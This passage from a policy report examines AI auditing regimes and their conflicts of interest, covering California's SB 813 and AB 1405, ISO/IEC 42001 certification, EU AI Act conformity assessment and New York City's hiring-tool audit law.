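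Paying auditors from a public or shared fund weakens the link between their fees and their findings. Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for outside evaluators in June 2026 so that they would not depend financially on any one developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Anthropic is one of the companies those evaluators would examine, but this part of its proposal would reduce its influence over them. Duflo and colleagues point out that a central fund isn't enough if auditees can still choose an auditor likely to favour them.

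If a regulator assigns auditors, organizations can't shop for one, provided the regulator has no stake in the result. A bad report on a benefits agency might embarrass the ministry in charge of it as much as the agency itself. An audit office that answers to the legislature, such as the US Government Accountability Office, would be a better choice to assign the auditor.

Liability makes a careless audit more expensive for the auditor, but it may also lead auditors to write vaguer conclusions. A claimant would have to discover that an audit had taken place, then prove that the auditor was careless and that a proper audit would have prevented the loss. Liability is therefore likely to work better for a hospital or a large customer that relied on the report and can afford lawyers.

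Oversight of auditors raises the chance of exposing errors only if the overseer looks for them, because auditees who receive a favourable report will rarely complain. Regular back-checks avoid this problem, and in Gujarat a one-in-five chance of a visit was part of a package that worked. The remedies also support one another, because a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks their work, and checks by the regulator don't remove the reason to be lenient if the client can dismiss the auditor.

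### Auditors nobody invited

Journalists, campaigners and academics can avoid the problem of fees by auditing without a contract. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the company's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which the company later confirmed. La Quadrature du Net also worked without a contract when it replicated the French family allowance fund's model. Such auditors have their own biases, since a campaign group may be looking for a scandal and a newsroom for a story, but the organisation they audit can't drop them for reporting a fault.

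A company can shut out researchers who try to audit its systems from outside. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers, saying it was protecting users' privacy. A company's terms of service may also forbid automated queries or fake accounts, which are often the only ways an outsider can test a system. Even a weak legal threat can stop a researcher who has no lawyer.

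In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compare audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and argue that AI policy has neglected third-party auditors. They conclude that more audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable, and that much depends on how institutions support the auditors. Legal protection for good-faith research and a right to obtain data would help. The protection would need conditions, because a fraudster could claim that an attack on a benefits agency's model was an audit.

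Uninvited audits can supplement paid audits but can't replace them. Uninvited auditors rarely get to see logs or interview staff, so they mostly find faults that show up in a system's outputs. They also choose their own targets, so they may never examine a dull system that harms a few thousand people.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state will designate auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors.

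An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some injury claims if a private body had certified their systems, and the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. That protection would have made a certificate far more valuable to developers, giving them more reason to seek a lenient certifier. A later version would have set up a seven-member state commission to write safety standards, but amendments in August 2026 removed the commission.

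The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO) and the procedures for suspending one. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies "reasonable market rates" but may not accept payment that depends on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

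SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or have an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A hospital could show a court its audit of the sepsis alarm, and a patient's lawyer could argue that the audit was inadequate because the auditor never visited a ward at night.

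AB 1405 has more force, although it doesn't require anyone to have an audit either. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. If a firm only measures how many sepsis cases the alarm catches, its work may not count as a covered audit unless a state law requires the hospital to have that kind of control.

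Registered auditors must name the standards they use, keep their evidence for ten years and tell the auditee about any gaps in their access. They may not stop their employees from reporting misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a claimant may never learn what the auditor found.

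The two laws deal with some conflicts of interest and leave others alone:

| Conflict | SB 813 (IVOs) | AB 1405 (registered auditors) |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee chooses and pays the auditor | Allowed | Allowed |
| Payment depends on the result | Barred | No specific ban, but a general duty of independence |
| The auditor reviews its own work | Left to the agency's criteria | Barred |
| A recent employee of the auditee does the audit | Left to the agency's criteria | Barred for 12 months if the person had a material role in what is under audit |
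| The auditor goes to work for the auditee | Left to the agency's criteria | Individuals can't seek or accept a job during the audit |
| The auditor wants repeat business | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Nobody re-checks the audit | No routine checks | The agency may investigate reports of misconduct |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) shows that the July 2025 version of the bill barred auditors from working for an auditee for 12 months after an audit. The final text would let them start negotiating a job with the auditee as soon as the audit ends. Neither law adopts random assignment, central payment or routine back-checks, so California has kept the features of the old Gujarat system that did most to encourage false reports.

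AB 1405 requires licensed accountants and their firms to register, but deems them to satisfy its rules on independence and report content if they follow their profession's own standards. The state accountancy board, which warned in 2025 of overlapping regulation, will investigate complaints about them. This arrangement avoids duplication, and accountants' independence rules are more developed than any that AI auditors have. However, a financial auditor who knows those rules well may know little about machine learning, and the state will rely on the profession's general duty of competence to deal with that.

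AB 1405 also has no express exemption for journalists or academics. Most outside tests probably don't count as covered audits, because they examine what a system does rather than a company's controls. The law is less clear about a researcher who uses leaked documents to check those controls. The agency could use its power to write regulations under the law to make clear that such work needs no registration.

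### Whether standards must come first

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and allied business groups argued that AB 1405 would mandate audits before there were comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). They expected costly and inconsistent audits that could damage trust in auditing. In another letter, the same groups described the current AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent".

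The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the main reply to the argument for waiting until audit standards exist. The bill set minimum rules for auditors but didn't require audits. AI audit firms already existed, largely because New York City required audits of hiring software, and they could borrow methods such as structured safety arguments from older fields. Developers' tests of their own systems are "equally unregulated", so waiting for standards means relying on those tests. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote the bill, so the committee's analysis isn't neutral.

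In 2026 the committee added that the business groups' complaint helps to explain why California had never passed a requirement for independent AI audits. Legislators had tried at least five times, and each time they removed the requirement, the governor vetoed the bill, or the bill had yet to pass. If there are too few qualified auditors to require audits, that is a reason to start deciding who is qualified. The Chamber has not supported a different way of doing that, which makes its position harder to accept.

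The Business Software Alliance (2026) argues more specifically that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for an IVO and doesn't require anyone to validate its methods independently, yet customers and courts may treat state designation as a mark of quality. The alliance would prefer accreditation under international standards. It also argues that nobody can tell which standards will count as "identified" in court, and that companies may feel they have to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which could face such audits, and the accounting firm EY, which could sell them.

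These criticisms are stronger against designation than against registration. Registering an auditor is not a claim that the auditor is good, and AB 1405 requires the state to say so on its website. SB 813 contains a similar disclaimer, but it covers only AI systems, not auditors, and the bill defines an IVO as an auditor with "demonstrated expertise". The agency still has until 2028 to ask applicants for proof of that expertise, for example by giving them a test system with known faults and counting how many they find.

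There is little evidence on auditors' skills. The Assembly committee mentions courses from bodies such as the Institute of Internal Auditors, but no results showing that people who take them find more faults. The institute says that internal auditors are unlikely to know every technical aspect of AI and may need outside specialists. The committee also cites a 2024 survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91 per cent of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. KPMG, which sells audits, ran the survey as part of a study of AI in financial reporting. The survey measured demand for audits and didn't test whether they work.

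### Virginia and the United Kingdom

Virginia decided to study the question before legislating. HB 797, which the governor signed in April 2026, directed a legislative commission to assess whether the state should have a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) required the commission to consider how large the risks are, whether anyone can measure them and what other states do. If the commission favoured a framework, it also had to examine whether a state agency could license IVOs. The report was due on 1 November 2026. The legislature's budget amendment, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provided $25,000 for the work, which is enough to review existing evidence but not to test how well auditors perform.

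Other jurisdictions may soon follow California and Virginia. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly audits of large frontier developers, and a draft federal bill from June 2026 would have a national centre license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms. It chose to start with professionals, judging it too early to accredit firms while standards were still being developed. It planned to have a consortium draft a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurance work requires, which could later support professional certification. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

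A 2024 UK government study counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain and estimated that they added about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 specialised in it. The others, including consultancies and large accounting firms, also sell other services, and some will want to sell advice to the clients they assess.

A professional body can expel a member who signs a false report, and the expulsion still applies if that member moves to another firm. Membership also gives a junior auditor a reason to refuse a manager's request to soften a finding. But the auditors in Gujarat already held certificates that the regulator could take away. A code of ethics will do little about the pressure to keep a client unless someone checks members' work and those who break the code lose the right to practise. Membership of the UK scheme would be voluntary, so an expelled auditor could keep selling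 audits to anyone who didn't ask for the credential.

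## Certificates and the bodies that check the certifiers

Most people who rely on an audit can't judge the auditor's work, and a certificate is meant to save them from having to. A certifier examines a product or organisation against a published standard, and a second body checks that the certifier is competent. This arrangement has long existed for lifts, laboratories and food, and standards bodies, certifiers and governments are now extending it to AI.

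### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run the AI it makes or buys. ISO and IEC write the standard but don't certify anyone. A hospital that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits the hospital and issues the certificate if it passes.

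An accreditation body checks the certifier. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Its assessors watch certifiers carry out real audits. In September 2025 UKAS was doing this in the UK, the US, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to gaining accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more had applications under way. Accreditation bodies also review one another, so that a customer in one country can accept a certificate from another.

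ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers in fields from factory quality to energy use, so it has no requirements specific to AI. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, says certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. Accreditation bodies can also use the standard as a checklist, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025).

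The rules for certifiers came out 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard they certify companies against. Some companies were certified before the rules came out. The AI developer Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, from a certifier that already had US accreditation. Certification is voluntary, and firms without accreditation can generally sell certificates, so a customer should ask who accredited the certifier and for which standard.

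### The audit, surveillance and withdrawal

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the hospital's policies, risk assessments and internal audit reports, and decide whether the hospital is ready for the full audit. In stage two, they interview staff and examine records to check whether people follow the procedures. For example, they might pick the latest update to the sepsis alarm and ask for the review that the hospital's policy requires.

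The auditors record each failure as a minor or major nonconformity. One missing signature would probably be minor, and the hospital could pass with a plan to fix the cause. Failing to review any update all year would be major, and the hospital would have to correct it before getting a certificate. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and carries out a fuller one before renewal. If it finds a serious or persistent failure, it suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the hospital hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. A displayed certificate may therefore be out of date, so customers should check its status with the certifier.

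Auditors look at samples, so a certified organisation may have systems that no auditor has examined. If the hospital runs 12 AI systems, and the auditors pick three at random at the first audit and at each of the two surveillance visits, the chance that they never examine the sepsis alarm is 0.75³, or 42 per cent. Sensible auditors would pick the riskiest systems first, but they rely partly on the hospital's own risk ratings to identify them.

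### What the certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a working method for managing AI. The organisation must set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, and review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on differences between groups.

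The benefits agency could therefore have a valid certificate while its fraud model held honest claims from one minority three times as often as everyone else's. The auditors would ask whether the agency had assessed that risk, decided what to do about it and kept records. If managers had examined the gap, accepted it and documented their reasons, the auditors might report no nonconformity, even if a court later found the gap unlawful.

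A company can also advertise that it is "ISO 42001 certified" even if the certificate covers only its management of a single product or department. The scope is written on the certificate, so a hospital buying the alarm should check that it includes the team that builds the alarm.

The certificate is still useful to a buyer who reads it this way, because a vendor with no named person in charge of updates, no fault log and no internal audit would struggle to get one.

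### Certifying a product

Product certifiers examine the product itself and work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) states that a body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 isn't competent to assess technical systems. A certifier accredited to audit a vendor's procedures may therefore have nobody who could test the vendor's model.

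The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, has run a product scheme for fingerprint, face and other biometric recognition since 2018. Approved laboratories test each component on volunteers. The first version of the requirements had three main criteria:

- The component accepts fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts by the wrong person.
- It rejects fewer than 3 in 100 attempts by the right person.
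- It accepts fewer than 20 per cent of attempts with each type of fake, such as a moulded fingerprint.

A buyer can learn from these criteria roughly how often the product will fail, which isn't possible from a statement that an organisation manages AI responsibly. But the criteria apply only to the product as tested. In early 2019 the fingerprint scanner in Samsung's Galaxy S10 phone became the first component to gain the certificate. That October a British owner discovered that anyone's finger could unlock the phone when it had a cheap gel screen protector on it. The scanner had been reading a pattern in the protector as a fingerprint, and Samsung fixed the fault with a software update. The laboratory's figures may well have been correct for a bare screen.

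Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI launched three AI schemes in October 2026, for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. A buyer of a certified language model needs to know which tasks the certificate covers.

A certifier can also examine the method an assurance firm uses. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) describes an option the UK government considered, in which a firm that runs performance tests or bias audits could get a certificate for that process. This would help customers compare firms sooner than a new profession could. But the government found that cost and delay had deterred many firms from a similar scheme in cyber security, and AI changes so fast that fixed criteria may soon be obsolete.

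### How the EU checks high-risk systems

In the EU a provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into use. The procedure depends on why the system is high-risk:

| System | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, benefits and policing | Annex VI, internal control | The provider |
| Listed biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
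| Other listed biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | The procedure in product law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Often a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state designates to carry out third-party assessments. *Article 43* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives this role to the public authority that enforces the Act when the system being assessed is a biometric one that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

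Under Annex VI, the benefits agency would assess its own fraud model. It would check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the model does too, and that the agency designed and monitors the model as the documentation describes. This is a first-party assessment, so no outsider has to approve the result, although the enforcement authority can ask for the documents later.

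Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can inspect training and test data and, if the provider's evidence is inadequate, run its own tests. It then issues a certificate and returns for periodic audits. The Act limits certificates to four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, after which the provider needs a reassessment.

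The technical documentation is the main evidence in both procedures. It describes the system's purpose, design and training data, how people oversee it, how it performs (including for particular groups), what could go wrong, and how the provider will monitor it once it is in use. After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and attaches the CE mark. Software can carry the mark digitally.

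A CE mark can rest on the provider's own assessment, though many buyers take it to mean that an independent body has approved the product. On the fraud model, the mark would mean only that the agency had approved its own work. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so buyers can quickly tell the difference. Jacobs and colleagues add that the mark doesn't protect a provider from liability for a defective product.

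### Gaps in the product procedures

The sepsis alarm follows the medical-device procedure, in which a notified body usually examines both the vendor's quality management and its technical documentation. Other product laws require less. Jacobs and colleagues mapped every procedure available for products under the AI Act and found that many involve no audit of the maker's quality management. For instance, a notified body may examine one specimen of a machine without checking how its maker will respond if the AI's performance gets worse. The procedures predate the Act and deal mainly with faults in physical production.

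The European Commission's proposal for the digital omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, would have required an audit of quality management in these cases. But Jacobs and colleagues warned that it would also delete the Act's own requirement to examine technical documentation, so under some product laws an assessor could approve a maker's procedures without examining the AI. The final Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes the change as a technical correction that aligns the assessment with providers' other duties. It also confirms that a maker can still use a procedure without a notified body where product law allows this for products that follow harmonised standards.

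They found a larger gap in custom-made medical devices, most of which need no outside assessment even when the risk is high. The AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs such an assessment, so AI in the exempt devices is not subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. This could include a program written to guide one patient's treatment. The four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which would have more work if more outside assessment were required, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the AI Act and the medical device law.

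### Which standards are finished

Harmonised standards turn the Act's broad requirements into specific ones. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, reviews the results and lists those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat the provider as compliant with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

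By October 2026 the Commission had listed one standard for high-risk AI, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service. The standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system, so a provider that follows it gets no presumption that its AI system is accurate, secure or properly overseen. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

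The standards on those subjects are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC sent the risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their national members for comment in May 2026. The forecast publication dates are January 2027 for the cyber security standard (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*) and 30 May 2027 for the record-keeping standard (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). If the Commission takes three months to list the record-keeping standard, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about three months to apply it before the duties for listed uses begin in December 2027.

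To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let delayed AI standards skip the final vote if national members had supported the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Members' comments on such a draft can't be taken up until the next version, so providers may build their systems around faults that experts have already pointed out.

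Providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they fully apply standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements, and the one finished standard, on quality management, isn't enough. Until the others are finished, any provider that has to complete an assessment would need a notified body. Finishing the standards will therefore make outside assessment optional.

### Who can assess

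To become a notified body, a certifier must first show that it is competent, usually through accreditation. A national authority then designates it and notifies the Commission and other member states. Only notified bodies may carry out the Act's third-party assessments, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification*.

News reports can easily confuse accreditation with designation. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA said it was the first organisation accredited to assess biometric systems under the Act, after approval by the Dutch accreditation council. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported this as official authorisation to carry out assessments. Accreditation shows competence, but DEKRA still needed designation before it could issue certificates under the Act. Company announcements are therefore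 a poor way to count notified bodies. The official count comes from the public list that the European Commission must keep up to date under *Article 35*.

Capacity may be a greater problem for medical AI, because so much of it needs outside assessment. In October 2025, the association of notified bodies for medical devices warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The omnibus addresses this with a single application for bodies that want designation under both medical-device law and the AI Act. Bodies already designated for products may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the Act's duties for products begin, so these bodies will need designation under the Act by the time the duties apply.

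Outside assessment may become less common. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, has warned that a planned reform of EU medical-device law would reduce independent checks and create exemptions from the AI Act. Its members would lose business, but a hospital that relies on a notified body to test whether an alarm works as claimed also has reason to follow the reform.

### When an update voids a certificate

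A certificate covers the system as it was when assessed, but AI systems change often. Under the AI Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Using the sepsis alert on children would count if the vendor had intended it for adults, but changing the alert's colour wouldn't.

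Retraining is harder to classify. Suppose the benefits agency retrains its fraud model each month. The model's purpose stays the same, but a month of unusual claims could make it less accurate or less fair. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The European Commission said it planned guidelines on what counts as a substantial change.

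The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way of approving changes in advance. Congress gave it the power in December 2022 to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI two years later. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and how the maker will release it.
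3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without filing a new application. Any change outside the plan is subject to the usual rules, which may require a new application.

For the sepsis alarm, the vendor might propose to retrain the model every three months on records from new hospitals, with no change to its inputs or the patients it covers. If an update passes whenever it detects no more than 2 percentage points fewer cases than the previous version, an alarm that initially detects 85 per cent of cases could fall to 77 per cent after four updates, below the 80 per cent the vendor claims, even though every update passed. The plan should therefore also compare each version with a fixed minimum. It should require fresh test data and limit how many versions the vendor may try, because repeated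 attempts make it more likely that a version passes by chance.

Approving a plan of changes in advance suits an alarm that changes predictably, but such a plan is much harder to write for a general-purpose model whose developer doesn't know what the next version will be able to do.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's procedures, so the organisation can usually replace every model it uses and remain certified if it follows its own process for doing so. It must still tell its certifier about major changes to its management or scope.

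### Whether certificates predict performance

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are recent, and no one appears to have published a test of whether the organisations that hold them have more accurate or fairer AI. The best available evidence comes from other industries.

The economist Benjamin Edelman studied privacy and trust seals on websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011). Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, judged by a security company's tests for problems such as spam and malicious downloads. Edelman argues that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and that the certifier did little to verify what they told it. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements had some positive value. AI certificates could also attract dubious customers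 if certifiers compete by making certification easy to get.

Management certificates have a better record. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster than those of similar companies. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs didn't. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching companies on past data can't fully rule that out. The results also concern business performance more than product safety.

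A management audit can miss a dangerous product, as happened at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit and never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine business records or inspect devices, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk devices.

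The PIP case can't show how often audits fail, and most AI providers aren't committing fraud. But the PIP auditors could have tested the silicone, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no duty to test a model. Researchers could study AI certificates as Edelman studied website seals, by comparing certified and uncertified products. For example, they could run the same job applications through both kinds of hiring tool and compare the errors. Until then, buyers have little reason to treat a management certificate as evidence of accuracy.

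### Whether standards can protect rights

The AI Act relies on technical standards to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Critics doubt that engineers can turn a right into a specification. In EU law, a practice that disadvantages one group can still be legal if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A court decides that on the facts of each case, which a fixed ratio cannot do. Fairness measures also conflict when groups have different rates of fraud, so a committee that put one of them in a standard would be deciding which claimants are harmed by errors.

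Critics also object to who sits on the committee. Writing a standard takes years of meetings, which large companies can pay staff to attend and most charities can't. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting after a complaint that the process falls short of the rule of law. The Commission replied that it reviews each standard before giving it legal effect, but that review comes after the committee has made its choices. People affected by a system may also have to pay to read the standard behind it, although the Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in a case about toy safety, that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

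Supporters can reply that rights have to be made measurable at some point. Without a standard, each provider picks its own measure and pass mark, with even less public involvement. Standards have also long contained value judgements, such as how much risk of electric shock is acceptable in a toaster.

A standard can help without settling what is lawful. It could require the benefits agency to measure wrongful holds for each group, report the uncertainty, and record who accepted any gap between groups and why. A claimant's lawyer would then have evidence that no agency has to produce today. This is a stronger case for standards than any argument for a universal fairness threshold, and it fits the only existing harmonised standard, which is about process. Officials might treat a complete file as proof that the gap is lawful. The Commission could reduce that risk by stating, when it lists such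 a standard, that the presumption of conformity covers the measuring and recording but not the size of the gap.

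## What happens when law requires an independent audit

Certification is usually voluntary, but a few laws now require an independent audit. New York City has the longest record. In July 2023 it began enforcing the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial software, specifically software for hiring and promotion. The EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require them of frontier AI developers from 2028.

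### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

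The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, if the output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that condition narrowly in 2023. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each. If the employer gives all three equal weight, it can use the same software without an audit.

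For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that advances and then the impact ratio. For a tool that scores people, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Both required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Asian women, but not age or disability. Neither has a pass mark, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

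Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and 250 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them come from one group, that group's applicants are four times as likely to get an interview.

The auditor must normally use records from the tool's actual use, which several employers can pool. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must still report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In the city's worked example of a selection tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American or Alaska Native women, at 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the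 ratio to 0.90. There is a good statistical reason for the exception, since a single selection can change a small group's ratio this much, but it also means that the law provides the least information about the smallest minorities.

An auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't be an employee of the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and the rule doesn't require any particular qualification. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance.

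### A search of 391 employers' websites

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined how employers responded in the first months. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

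| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Those figures don't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because some don't use such tools, some may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition, and others may have posted a report where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law. The students didn't submit applications, so they would also have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample came mainly from organisations that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, and employers of warehouse or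 shop staff may behave differently.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers left out about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. Another published its audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its software.

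In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors were recalling confidential work, so nobody can check their estimate. But selective publication would produce the pattern Wright and colleagues found, and it is a simpler explanation than almost every tool being fair.

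An employer could reasonably decide that publishing a bad result is a greater legal risk than ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring it for a year costs at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.6 could support a federal investigation or a discrimination lawsuit costing much more.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144 and called the city's system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the reviewers made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and that three-quarters of the calls never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff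 told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The DCWP checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the way employers posted results. The department did not use its enforcement workbook for such checks or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Because all 32 companies had published an audit, the Comptroller's count doesn't cover employers that should have published one and didn't.

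The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But its hotline sent most callers elsewhere, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, use the technology office's expertise and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

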